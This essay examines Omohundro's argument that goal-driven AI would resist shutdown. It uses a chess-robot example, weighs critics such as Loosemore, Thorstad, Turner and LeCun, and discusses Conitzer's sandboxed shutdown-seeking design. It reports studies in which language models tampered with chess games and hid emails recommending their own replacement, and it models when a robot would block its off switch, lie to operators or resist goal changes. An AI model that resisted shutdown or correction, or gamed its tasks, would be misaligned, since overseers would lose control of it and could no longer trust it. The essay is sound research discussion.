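The 2018 post from Utrecht, whose search-space objection came up earlier, makes a stricter case against Omohundro. It is unsigned and came from REINS, Jan Broersen's project at Utrecht's Department of Philosophy and Religious Studies. Its author first argues that chess programs have no goals, since winning is the designers' goal and the program is just their method of going through the possible moves. But the author is willing to speak of the program's goals for convenience, and rests the case on what winning means for a chess program, which is reaching certain positions by legal moves. That goal refers to nothing off the board, so the author says it "makes no sense" to suggest that more computing power would lead the program to pursue it there.

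The author anticipates the reply that somebody might give a chess player a wider search space, and answers that this is "begging the question". If people taught chess to a military drone that can identify combatants and kill them, they should not be surprised if it killed its opponent. That conclusion follows only because they started with a machine built to kill.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread makes the same complaint about Omohundro's claims in general. The commenter wrote that they are correct in the way that "P implies P" is correct, because Omohundro imagines an entity with certain properties and then argues that it would have them. The commenter added that nobody has a compelling reason to expect such an entity, since most humans aren't built that way, the AI programs of the time weren't either, and the more capable programs showed no tendency to become more like it.

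These are two complaints, and the one about circularity is weaker. The drone's designers gave it the ability to kill people and the goal of winning at chess, but nobody told it to kill people in order to win. People who build a machine like that may well be surprised, since each part makes sense by itself. Responsible Intelligent Systems concedes that a chess player with a wide enough range of actions can be expected to find the tactics Omohundro describes, which is most of his argument. Whether anyone will build such a machine is a separate question that his argument can't settle. The Utrecht researchers gave their own answer in the project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds. They wrote that warnings of an AI takeover "have no ground", and that the danger lies in overestimating machines and handing them responsibilities they can't manage.

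### What the machine must have

Stockfish fails to resist for several reasons at once, and it helps to separate them. To behave like Omohundro's robot, a machine needs all of the following:

- **A goal about events in the world.** The robot's utility function counts games that it actually wins, and it wins none without power. Stockfish rates positions, and it gives a forced mate in three moves the same value even if somebody is about to unplug the computer after the first.
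- **A world model that includes itself and the switch.** The robot has to represent the fact that it is a machine in a room, that a certain movement of somebody's hand will turn it off, and that its games will then stop. A robot arm that tracked the pieces and its own joints, but not its power cable, would lose power without having foreseen it.
- **Actions that can affect the switch.** These needn't be physical. A machine that can only print text might still persuade its operator to leave it running.
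- **Choice by predicted consequences.** The robot has to predict what each action would lead to and pick one on that basis.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook because a machine can appear to meet it without doing so. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that fires a laser at whatever its camera registers as blue. It has a body and acts in the world, and an onlooker might say its goal is to rid the world of blue things, but it makes no predictions. If someone walked up to disconnect it, it would go on scanning for blue, even if many blue objects remained.

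Omohundro's argument has content only if the machine itself makes predictions and they affect what it does. It is not enough that someone can describe the machine as pursuing a goal. A participant in the LessWrong thread pointed out that one could describe a leaf in the wind as optimizing for whatever path the laws of physics give it, and that a theory broad enough to cover the leaf predicts nothing.

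Omohundro stated some of these conditions, though not together. His Memphis definition includes a goal and actions in the world. He also assumed that the system has "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". In 2013, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* made the example a "rational chess robot", and the word "rational" implies a rule for choosing actions. He thought a system would develop a model of itself on its own, because it would want to improve itself and would need to understand itself first. This may be true of a system that can already consider changing its own code. Stockfish can't, because it considers only legal chess moves.

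The list also helps test the charge of circularity. None of the four conditions mentions survival or resistance, and a machine can meet all of them and still leave the switch alone, as the robot in the earlier arithmetic did when the risk of shutdown was small enough. So the description of the machine doesn't assume resistance. Whether the machine resists also depends on the stakes and on exactly what its goal rewards.

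### Loosemore: only one kind of design

Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College, objected to the way Omohundro's machine chooses in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He quoted the opening of Omohundro's 2008 paper and nicknamed its robot the "Gobbling Psychopath". He argued that such predictions seem inevitable only to people who assume that every future AI will have one particular design, which he called Canonical Logical AI.

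A machine of this type stores its knowledge in symbols that each stand for something definite, such as a rook or an operator. It combines them into statements, gives each statement a degree of truth, and derives new statements by rules. A separate component holds its goals in the same form, breaks them into subgoals, and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Loosemore contrasted this with "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. A single element need not mean anything by itself. The machine's motives would be spread out in the same way, so no one line of code could make it pursue a single aim. He counted about seven billion swarm systems with human-level intelligence, all of them people, and no logical AIs.

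Loosemore then argued that the logical design is incoherent. He claimed that its advocates assume the machine will not reconsider a conclusion once it has reached it, even when its engineers protest that something must have gone wrong. He called this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He objected that an intelligent machine would know that its information can be out of date, its probabilities mistaken and its searches cut short, so it could not treat its conclusions as beyond question. He thought that only a machine that did treat them that way could be single-minded enough to deserve Omohundro's comparison with a sociopath.

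The best reply appears in the discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, where a commenter distinguishes being infallible about logic from being infallible about goals. Suppose the chess robot calculates that it will win more games if it blocks the switch. A humble robot would check its calculation, since the operator might only be reaching for a coffee cup, or blocking the switch might take longer than it thought. If the operator then says that nobody ever wanted it to resist, the robot can accept this as a fact about the operator that doesn't change how many games it will win.

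Loosemore's argument works better against the machine in his title, which is given the task of making people happy and puts them all on a dopamine drip. Its programmers' horror is at least some evidence about whether the plan will make people happy. Programmers' reactions provide much less evidence about how many chess games a plan will win.

His point about design doesn't depend on the doctrine and is harder to answer. When someone in the same discussion said that an AI does not expect its goal statement to be fallible, another participant asked "Which AI?" and complained that people were treating a feature of one architecture as universal. *AI prediction case study 5* finds a similar assumption in Omohundro, who puts all utility-maximizing agents in one category and expects them to behave similarly.

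Omohundro had claimed that his argument covered every architecture. On a fair reading, he meant that a system's materials don't matter as long as it can predict the effects of its actions and choose accordingly. He also expected self-improvement to turn machines of every design into rational economic agents. Loosemore expected the opposite, that a logical AI would notice the flaw in its design and rebuild itself as a swarm. No machine that could redesign itself in these ways existed in 2014, so there was little basis for choosing between the two predictions except their arguments.

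The seven billion human examples don't much help either Loosemore or Omohundro. People don't try to maximize a single number, which favors Loosemore. But most people will fight hard to avoid being killed, so a swarm design is evidently compatible with self-protection, even if natural selection produced it in people, as it did in Omohundro's insects.

### Language models that left the board

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks and so are more like Loosemore's swarm than his logical AI. Nobody writes a utility function for chess into them. In the 2025 study *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to beat a chess engine. Specification gaming is behavior that scores well by the letter of a task but that the people who set the task didn't intend.

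The engine was Stockfish, which plays far better than any of the models, so they had almost no chance of winning fairly. The researchers also gave the models a scratchpad where they could write out their reasoning before each move. When the models couldn't win, some tampered with the game. According to *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025), on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote in one losing position that its task was to beat a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

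In these games, a chess player went outside the rules of chess to win. Stockfish's possible actions were the legal moves, while the language model represented its situation more generally, with the game as something on a computer that it could alter. The Utrecht argument that a chess program's goal has no meaning off the board still holds for Stockfish, but it doesn't apply to a system that gets its goal as a sentence in English.

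The study does not show shutdown resistance. Nobody in the reported task was trying to turn the model off, and winning by tampering serves a goal that ends with the current game. The model needed some understanding of the computer it was working on, but it didn't need to represent itself as a machine that somebody might switch off. Its motive is also unclear, because a model told to win might tamper either because it puts winning above everything else or because it interprets the instruction as permitting any method, as o1-preview's note rather suggests. Only the first motive much resembles that of Omohundro's robot.

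Later experiments have found similar behavior outside chess. In *Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025), which used tic-tac-toe, the models' most common exploit was to alter the game state directly. Some of the examples come from runs labeled "creative" and "evil", which suggests that some instructions encouraged rule-breaking. The examples are therefore weak evidence of what models do unprompted.

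Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, called the chess study's setting a toy and built eight new settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, the model has to summarize some articles, but one article's file is empty, and the model can score well by inventing a summary. Every leading model they tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least.

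They also compared four pairs of models before and after reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for successful answers. In every pair, the trained model gamed its tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. This counts somewhat against the LessWrong commenter who saw no tendency for more capable programs to become more like Omohundro's machines. Part of the increase may reflect ability, since some of the models without this training couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. When the researchers told models not to exploit particular features of a task, or let them give up on it, the rate fell substantially but not to zero.

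One of the eight settings is closer to the chess robot than the chess study is. The model works as an email assistant and decides which messages its user should read. In one message, a colleague recommends replacing the assistant with a better one. In a control version, the colleague recommends replacing the user's Slack assistant, a different product. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count it as specification gaming if a model hides the first message more often than the second. Hiding the first message would make the model's own replacement less likely, but they attribute the behavior to a concern with getting a high rating. It could equally come from a concern with staying in use, and we can't determine which explanation is right by comparing the two emails.

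## Changing the robot's goal: when avoiding shutdown stops paying

A machine can fully understand its off switch and still let somebody press it. The chess robot resists because it expects to win many more games if left on, and winning is its only goal. For an equally capable robot with a different goal or in a different situation, the same kind of calculation often favours not interfering with the switch.

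The philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed for this when he restated Omohundro's idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. He claimed only that certain subgoals help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" (quoted in Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). On his account, an agent has a reason to survive only if its goal extends some way into the future and it could advance that goal by still being around.

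Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge that the agent might resist. He pointed out that filing a tax return serves most of the goals people have, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. The tax example fits the chess robot better than the comparison with hunger. The robot blocks the switch because 990 wins are more than 500, and if blocking it no longer led to more wins, the robot would have no separate urge to survive that kept it resisting.

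### Fifteen wins left

In the original example, the robot expects 1,000 more wins, estimates a 50% chance of shutdown, and can block the switch for certain by giving up ten wins. If its goal instead covers only the current tournament, in which it expects 15 more wins, allowing shutdown gives it 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 expected wins, and blocking gives it 15 − 10 = 5. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone, although it is as intelligent as before and knows as much about the switch.

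With these numbers, the robot expects the same number of wins from blocking shutdown as from risking it when it has 20 wins ahead of it. Suppose it wins 20 games a day and its goal expires on Friday at midnight. On Monday morning it has 100 wins ahead of it, so it would rather block shutdown (90 expected wins) than risk it (50). By Friday afternoon fewer than 20 wins remain, so it would rather risk shutdown. Someone who tested the robot only then would find it docile and might wrongly conclude that it had been docile all week.

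A deadline also protects the operator only against resistance that would lose the robot many wins. If the robot could keep the operator away with a quick lie that lost it only one, it would do better by lying whenever it had more than two wins to come.

A goal of winning only the current game is the extreme case, since the robot has at most one win to protect. It still has a reason to resist shutdown until the game ends. If it would win with 90% probability when left running, a 50% risk of shutdown cuts that to 45%. Blocking the switch might use up time on its clock and reduce its chances to 80%, but that is still much better than 45%.

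The robot may still have a small reason to avoid shutdown after the game is over. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* describes a version of Bostrom's best-known thought experiment in which a very powerful AI has the goal of making exactly one million paper clips. In Bostrom's story, the AI can never be quite certain it has made them, so it always has some reason to count again. The chess robot might similarly think there is one chance in a thousand that the arbiter will reverse the result, and that it could argue its case if it stayed on. Staying on would then be worth at most a thousandth of a win, but that is enough reason to avoid shutdown if the robot's goal gives no value to anything else it could be doing.

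This problem looks fixable if the designers think of it. They could subtract a hundredth of a win for every hour the robot runs after the game, so that it would lose more by arguing with the arbiter for an hour than it could gain.

### When resistance might fail

In an earlier variant, blocking worked only half the time but was still worth 742.5 wins, because a failed attempt left the robot facing the same risk as before. A real operator would probably respond to a failed attempt by switching the robot off at once. Suppose blocking succeeds with probability *s*, and failure means certain shutdown. Blocking is then worth *s* × 990 wins and doing nothing is still worth 500, so the robot resists only if *s* is above about 50.5%. If blocking works half the time, the robot expects 495 wins from it and doesn't resist.

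With the earlier symbols (*W* for wins if left running, *p* for the risk of shutdown and *c* for the cost of blocking), the condition is

$$s\,(W - c) > (1 - p)\,W.$$

The less likely the operator is to press the switch, the more likely blocking it must be to succeed before the robot should try. If the risk of shutdown is only 5%, doing nothing gives 950 expected wins, and blocking has to succeed about 96% of the time to beat that.

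Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, makes a similar point about conflict between AI systems and humanity. He argues that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in an AI that could plausibly but not confidently overpower people than in an extremely powerful one. The weaker AI is less likely to win a fight, so it also has less motive to start one. On this view, to predict aggression we need to know the AI's goal and also compare what it expects from cooperating with what it expects from aggression, including the chance that the aggression fails.

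People can influence this comparison by making cooperation more attractive. If an operator promised the robot 800 more wins before switching it off, blocking would have to succeed about 81% of the time to be the better option. Shulman's suggestions include building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy in full. A robot whose goal counts only its first 200 wins gains nothing by resisting an operator who will let it reach 200.

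He also suggests that people make credible commitments, whose effect depends on how much the robot trusts its operator. If blocking shutdown would succeed 55% of the time, it is worth 544.5 wins on average. A promise of 800 wins beats that only if the robot is at least 69% sure that the operator will keep it, assuming that a broken promise means immediate shutdown. So a modest offer from a trustworthy operator may give the robot more reason to accept shutdown than a generous one from an operator with a poor record.

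Goldstein is less hopeful about such bargains in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He applies a standard model of war, in which two sides fight because they fail to find a deal that both would prefer to fighting. He argues that two causes of failure are especially likely between AIs and humans: trouble with commitment and bad information. The information is bad partly because people find it hard to measure what an AI can do. In the chess example, suppose the operator thinks the robot would succeed in blocking shutdown 30% of the time. The operator would then think blocking is worth 297 wins to the robot and expect an offer of 300 to be enough. If the robot's own estimate is 60%, it values blocking at 594 wins and refuses.

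Shulman's reassurance also weakens as the robot becomes more powerful. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) mathematically model an agent that gathers resources and uses them to pursue its goal. The modeled agent trades and cooperates only while doing so brings it more than force or other means would. For the chess robot, as *s* approaches certainty, the operator would have to offer nearly 990 wins, which amounts to not switching it off.

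### A successor that plays as well

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that a machine that maximizes paper clips has an incentive to preserve itself, assuming it predicts that its destruction would leave the universe with fewer paper clips. That assumption fails if something else would make the clips instead.

Imagine that a chess club owns the robot and will certainly replace it with a new model that would also win 1,000 games. The old robot's response depends on whose wins its goal counts, which nobody needed to specify before. If it counts only its own wins, it gives no value to its successor's wins and will resist being replaced. If it counts wins by any of the club's robots, replacement gives 1,000 wins and blocking it gives 990, so the robot allows the replacement.

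The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* includes a "pathological case" in which two AIs have the same goals and the less capable one might destroy itself so that the stronger one can take over. Bostrom thought that software that can copy itself might not care much whether any particular machine survives. Such an agent wants its goal pursued, whether by itself or by another system.

Omohundro remarks that each copy would trust its own commitment to the goal more than the others'. This gives the robot a reason to hesitate before stepping aside. If its successor might have a different goal and win no games, the robot should step aside only if it is more than 99% sure that the successor shares its goal. If blocking didn't reduce the robot's wins, any doubt would be enough to make it resist. But Omohundro's point applies to copies that are only as good as the original. If a successor with the same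 goal would win 1,200 games, the robot needs to be only 82.5% sure.

A successor removes the old robot's motive to resist shutdown only if it makes the old robot superfluous, for instance because the club has a single seat at the tournament. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, Omohundro noted that several copies of a system might together produce more utility than one. If the club has room for two robots and will run the new one in any case, the old robot can add its own 990 wins to the successor's 1,000 by resisting shutdown.

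The robot will also resist a successor that carries on only part of its goal. If the new model divides its time between chess and checkers and wins 500 games of chess, allowing the replacement is worth 500 and blocking it is still worth 990. The same calculation applies if the operator leaves the old robot running and rewrites its goal. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, whose paper Thorstad lists among the replies to instrumental convergence, think the argument about rewritten goals gets the timing wrong. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to any goal it has. By the time the chess playing suffers, the robot no longer has that goal, so it is never irrational by its own standards.

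This seems right about an agent that finds itself with a new goal. It is less convincing about a robot that maximizes expected utility, because that robot chooses before the rewrite, while its utility function still counts only chess. At that point, accepting the change scores 500 and refusing it scores 990. The timing problem also has more to do with changing a robot's goal than with switching it off.

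### More than one goal

Omohundro stipulated that his robot cares only about chess. Thorstad objects that artificial agents may have many final goals, and that self-preservation may help with one of them without helping with the whole set. If an agent wants both to win at chess and to respect people's preferences, its goals conflict when those people ask it to shut down. To predict what it will do, we would need to know all its goals and how much weight it gives each.

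A robot might, for example, count disobeying a clear request as a loss of 300 wins. When its operator asks it not to touch the switch, blocking is worth 990 − 300 = 690, which still beats 500. If it counts disobedience as a loss of 700 wins, blocking is worth only 290 and it complies. So adding respect for people's wishes to the robot's goals isn't enough by itself; that respect also needs enough weight. A weight of 700 wins works for a robot with 1,000 wins ahead of it, but would fail for one that expects a million and could gain nearly 500,000 by disobeying. The weight would have to grow with what the robot could gain by disobeying, or respect for people would have to take priority over chess altogether.

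This calculation resembles the one for the earlier penalty for blocking the switch, but respect for people's wishes would discourage more ways of avoiding shutdown. A robot that loses utility only for blocking the switch could instead lie to its operator or secretly start a copy of itself. If it respected its operator's wishes, it would have a reason not to do those things either, even if its designers never thought of them.

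Omohundro could accept all this, since a strong enough respect for people's wishes would explicitly counteract the self-protection drive. He and Thorstad would still disagree about which machines we should expect. Omohundro treats the robot with no such respect as the default, and Thorstad asks for a reason to think so. Thorstad claims only that the argument from instrumental convergence needs an assumption about whether machines will respect people's wishes, and that its defenders haven't supplied one. He does not claim to have shown that machines will respect them.

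Thorstad mainly asks whether an agent would resist shutdown when its actions are about to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, rather than whether it would resist in general. Such a catastrophe would itself frustrate many final goals. Even Omohundro's later robot, which wants to beat good players, might have too few opponents left. To show that agents would resist in these cases, somebody has to argue either that they will place no final value on things like human welfare, or that their other goals will often outweigh the catastrophe. This is a fair demand, but it doesn't challenge the smaller claim that agents would resist shutdown when less is at stake, and a robot that disables its off switch to finish a tournament is a problem even if nobody's survival depends on it.

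### How many goals favour staying on?

So only some goals favour resisting shutdown. *AI prediction case study 5* divides Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with the drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence for the weak claim in his paper. One way to argue for the strong claim is to count goals and show that most favour staying on.

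Alexander Turner and colleagues did this in 2021 with a mathematical model of an agent that moves between states and gets a reward in each. In a simple example, a robot can either switch itself off permanently or stay on and settle permanently in one of nine other end-states. We don't know its goal, so we draw a value for each of the ten end-states independently from the same distribution. The robot chooses the end-state with the highest value. Each is equally likely to have the highest value, so the robot switches itself off in one case in ten and stays on in the other nine.

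The result doesn't depend much on the distribution. If you assign any ten different values to the end-states in every possible order, being off gets the highest value in exactly a tenth of the cases. Turner and colleagues proved more general results. Roughly, when an agent is patient and the environment has certain symmetries, the action that keeps more end-states within reach is better under most ways of assigning rewards, and shutdown keeps only one within reach.

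"Most" here means most ways of shuffling the values, not most machines that people will build. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the values are independent. If the nine end-states are nine rooms in which the robot could play chess, a goal that rates one of them highly will probably rate the others highly too. In the extreme case where all nine always have the same value, being off is best half the time.

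Gallow's conclusion that random desires give no better than even odds of self-preservation can be reconciled with Turner's result, for example by counting more than one outcome in which the robot is off. The small example counts only one, although the world carries on after a robot shuts down. If the robot could choose, before switching itself off, which of nine different futures would follow, there would be nine end-states with the robot off and nine with it on, and being off would be best half the time.

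If the robot has no say in what happens after it shuts down, switching off is more like a gamble over those nine futures. The average of nine random values will rarely beat the best of nine others, so the robot is again more likely to prefer staying on. Gallow finds that random desires bias an agent towards choices that leave less to chance and keep more choices open later, but he thinks such biases only weakly support predictions of catastrophe.

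Nathaniel Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty about what it means for an action to promote a goal. Bostrom's thesis relies on some such notion, and the chess example shows that the answer can depend on what the action is compared with. If blocking succeeds 60% of the time, it yields 594 expected wins, so it promotes chess wins compared with doing nothing (500) but not compared with accepting an offer of 800. Sharadin examines two philosophical accounts of promotion, one based on raising the goal's probability and the other on how well an action fits the goal. He argues that neither supports the frightening conclusions people have drawn from instrumental convergence. We can avoid the dispute for the chess robot by comparing the expected wins of all its options, because we know its goal and have all the numbers. We can't do this for a thesis about unknown goals in unknown situations.

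*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites experiments by Yuri Burda and colleagues in which agents played video games out of curiosity. The agents learned to avoid dying, although survival was not part of their goal. They did so even where dying only sent them back to the beginning of the game, because the beginning had become too familiar. But this is one goal in one kind of environment, and an agent that preferred familiar things might have died as often as it could.

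### Goals learned in training

People don't pick a machine's goal at random, and now they often don't write it down either. Instead, they train the machine by rewarding good performance, and it ends up with whatever goal the training produces. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the counting argument to this case in 2023. Thorstad sets out their reasoning in some detail before criticizing it.

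Krakovna and Kramar assume that the rewards a trained agent has learned to pursue, whatever they are, lead it to perform optimally in the states it visited during training. Training does not constrain how it values the states it didn't visit. The agent then reaches a new state, where it can shut itself down or go to other states it never visited in training.

Their argument works by swapping two values. Suppose a chess robot was trained in a laboratory with no off switch and is now in a tournament hall that has one. It might have learned a reward function that gives 5 for every step it spends switched off and 3 for every step it spends in a certain corner of the hall, where it can stay indefinitely. That robot switches itself off. Swapping the two numbers produces a function that gives the same rewards as the old one in the laboratory, so both fit the training equally well. But a robot with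 the new function gets 5 for the corner and 3 for being off, so it stays in the corner instead of switching itself off.

Whether the second robot avoids shutdown depends on how patient it is. Agents in this model multiply a reward that is *t* steps away by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If walking to the corner takes one extra step that earns nothing, the two options are worth

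$$\text{off: } \frac{3}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{corner: } \frac{5\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The corner is better whenever γ is above 0.6. In general, if γ is high enough, every reward function that favours shutdown has a counterpart that fits the training just as well and favours staying on. If the hall has nine such corners, each shutdown-favouring function has nine counterparts. If all ten are equally likely, the chance that the robot switches itself off falls to about one in ten.

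Thorstad accepts the theorem but rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. He asks the reader to imagine finding somebody's pet albino snake unattended. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. You have probably never faced this choice, but nobody would conclude that you have only a one-in-four chance of walking away, because you have learned about theft and cruelty from other cases. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, and a model that has learned to honour requests may honour an unfamiliar request to shut down.

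The robot's chance of switching itself off depends on how likely training makes each function. If training makes the shutdown-favouring function *w* times as likely as each of its nine twins, that chance is *w*/(*w* + 9). It is 10% when *w* is 1, 50% when *w* is 9, and about 92% when *w* is 99. The theorem doesn't give the value of *w*, which depends on how training shapes a system.

Thorstad seems right that equal likelihood is a poor description of real training. But machines may not generalize in a way that favours shutdown. A robot trained only to win might have learned to get round obstacles, and it might treat the off switch as another obstacle. In that case, *w* would be below 1 and resistance would be even more likely than the theorem implies. Thorstad is sympathetic to the worry that current training includes little experience of shutdown requests, and to the proposal that developers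 should include more. People can check and change what training contains, so this claim is more useful than a count of all the goals that training leaves open.

### A robot that wants to be off

The most direct way to change how the robot responds to its off switch is to give it the goal of being off. Omohundro set this goal aside as "perverse", but some later writers have proposed it as a safety measure.

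Designers can produce such a goal by accident surprisingly easily. Suppose they score the robot −1 for each game it loses and zero for everything else. If it expects to lose 100 of its next thousand games, its expected score for staying on is −100. Being off scores zero, the highest possible score, so the robot has a reason to switch itself off. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proved a similar result in 2016 for an idealized learning agent. Changing the scale of the agent's rewards, without changing their ranking, can turn it from self-preserving to suicidal.

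Conitzer describes two ways to get useful work out of a machine whose goal is to be switched off. Its designers can give it a secondary objective to pursue if it fails to shut itself down, or they can promise to switch it off once it has done a reasonable job. He credits Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson with the closest earlier proposal, in which people offer an AI a shutdown button in exchange for finished tasks. An AI too weak to reach the button on its own does the tasks, but one with dangerous abilities can reach it and turns itself off.

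To arrange this, Conitzer puts the machine inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The designers make the outer one as strong as they can and the inner one weak enough that any worrying ability would let the machine escape it. They put a simple shutdown button just outside the inner one. If they worry that the machine will get unrestricted access to the web, they can set up a public web page and shut the machine down the first time it visits. If they worry that it will manipulate people, they can give it puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating anyone, and open the inner sandbox when it solves them.

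Conitzer acknowledges that this could go wrong. The machine might shut itself down by blowing up the world, first create other powerful AIs to make sure it stays off, or delay its shutdown while it rearranges things to improve its chances. Wording the goal more carefully doesn't entirely solve the problem. If the goal is to press the button, the machine might find a way to press it without shutting down, and might then gather resources to make sure it had really pressed it. If the goal is to be off, it may turn itself off some other way that nobody would like. Conitzer suggests combining the two goals, so that the machine aims to press the button and thereby shut down.

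He also points out that a machine that can't yet reach the button may try to gain power to reach it. This is Omohundro's argument about resources, with being switched off as the final goal instead of chess. The machine could also try to frighten its operator into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson discuss this objection and think their proposal can overcome it. If the operator switched the robot off at the first sign of trouble, the robot would have no reason to do anything worse than show that sign, but it might then do very little work.

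Even a well-behaved machine might waste time looking for the shutdown button. Conitzer thinks designers can arrange for it to give up after a short try and turn to its task, but whether he is right depends on how much more it values being off. Suppose shutdown is worth 1,000 wins more to a chess robot than anything it could do by staying on, and a day spent trying to escape and reach the button means 20 fewer wins. If a day's effort has a 1% chance of succeeding, it is worth 10 wins on average, so the robot plays chess. At 5% it is worth 50, so the robot keeps trying. But if shutdown takes absolute priority over chess, as the phrase "primary goal" may suggest, the robot should keep trying as long as effort improves its chances at all.

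Conitzer sketches a proof that the scheme would prevent people from ever creating a dangerous AI. It requires these assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- People will test a machine at a level in between before they try anything stronger.
- That machine will immediately escape and press the button.
- People will then stop building stronger ones.

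If all of this holds, the developer always gets a warning in time from a machine that can escape only the inner sandbox. But a developer who goes straight from a machine that can't escape the inner sandbox to one that can escape both skips that machine and gets no warning.

The last assumption may be the hardest to satisfy, because it concerns people. A company whose expensive new system keeps turning itself off will be tempted to keep strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the system until it does its job. Conitzer also worries that the system could work well for years, people could come to depend on it completely, and it could then find a way to switch itself off. He suggests making the ways out of the inner sandbox puzzles that a machine solves either right away or never.

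## The coffee-fetching robot and the off-switch game

Even a robot with a goal it can reach in five minutes may have a reason to disable its off switch. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.

The coffee robot seems to have first appeared in print in June 2016, in Russell's Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* He wrote that a robot with fetching coffee as its "sole directive" would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. The article doesn't mention Omohundro, although Russell compares the danger to a global chess match against superintelligent machines. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a technical paper that Russell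 co-wrote, cites Omohundro's 2008 paper for the argument about self-preservation and Russell's article for the line about the coffee.

The chess robot values every game it will ever win, so even an unlikely threat can be worth removing. The coffee robot has only one cup to deliver, so it wouldn't run a 2% risk of spilling the coffee to remove a 1% chance of being switched off.

The errand also differs from the chess games because it is done for a person. The chess robot's wins count whether or not anyone wants them, but coffee is worth fetching only if somebody wants to drink it. A robot that kills that person to make sure of the delivery has followed its instruction but defeated the purpose. Russell's robot would do this if it were the surest way to deliver the coffee, because its directive is only about coffee. Russell proposes giving the robot the goal of serving the person and leaving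 it unsure what that person wants.

### LeCun and Russell, 2019

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had often said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell told *Vanity Fair* that this was "simply and mathematically false", because any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct to make it want to dominate others. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell and several other researchers argued with him in the comments. A reader saved the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

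Russell made his argument with a small mathematical model. An agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a human has some probability, "however small", of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. He said that the best plan for fetching the coffee necessarily includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the agent any hatred or survival instinct. This is correct if pressing the button has no downside, but any downside would outweigh a small enough risk of shutdown.

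Zador objected that killing people is risky, since they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves, and that a robot too powerful to worry about this would have plenty of other ways to survive, such as putting a forcefield around its off switch. He compared the killer robot to someone who solves *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638, which is a solution but hardly the natural one. Russell replied that people are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. Zador's objection is a good argument against predicting that robots would kill, but not against predicting that they would resist shutdown, since putting a forcefield around the off switch is a way of resisting it.

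LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them bad objectives with no safeguards. He gave five reasons not to worry:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its reason to preserve itself disappears.
- Designers would put safeguards into its objective.
- They would keep a way to add new terms to the objective when it misbehaved.
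- Even a very intelligent machine is open to physical attack, much as people are to viruses.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power.

The first is true, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to switch the robot off before the coffee arrives. The third seems the most important, because people rarely foresee every way an objective can go wrong. But a robot that cares only about coffee has a reason to stop people from adding terms to its objective, just as the chess robot has a reason to stop them from adding checkers to its goal. LeCun's remedy therefore works only if the machine already lets people correct it.

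LeCun's best argument was that a car without brakes would kill people, but nobody concludes that cars are hopeless, because manufacturers fit brakes. He was disputing what people will build, which the coffee model doesn't address. Russell answered that Facebook, LeCun's own employer, had once chosen content to maximize clicks and later stopped because, Russell said, it was the wrong objective. LeCun found this unremarkable, since the company had noticed the side effects and changed the objective. The example supports Russell on how easily people give powerful systems bad objectives, but it supports LeCun only for systems that can't interfere with the correction, as Facebook's ranking software presumably couldn't.

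LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, and gave orangutans as an example of an intelligent but unsociable animal that doesn't try to dominate. The claim about subgoals doesn't hold for a robot that maximizes expected utility. Its reason to stay on is as strong as its reason to fetch the coffee, because it has to stay on to fetch it. Orangutans also protect themselves, even if they don't try to dominate others.

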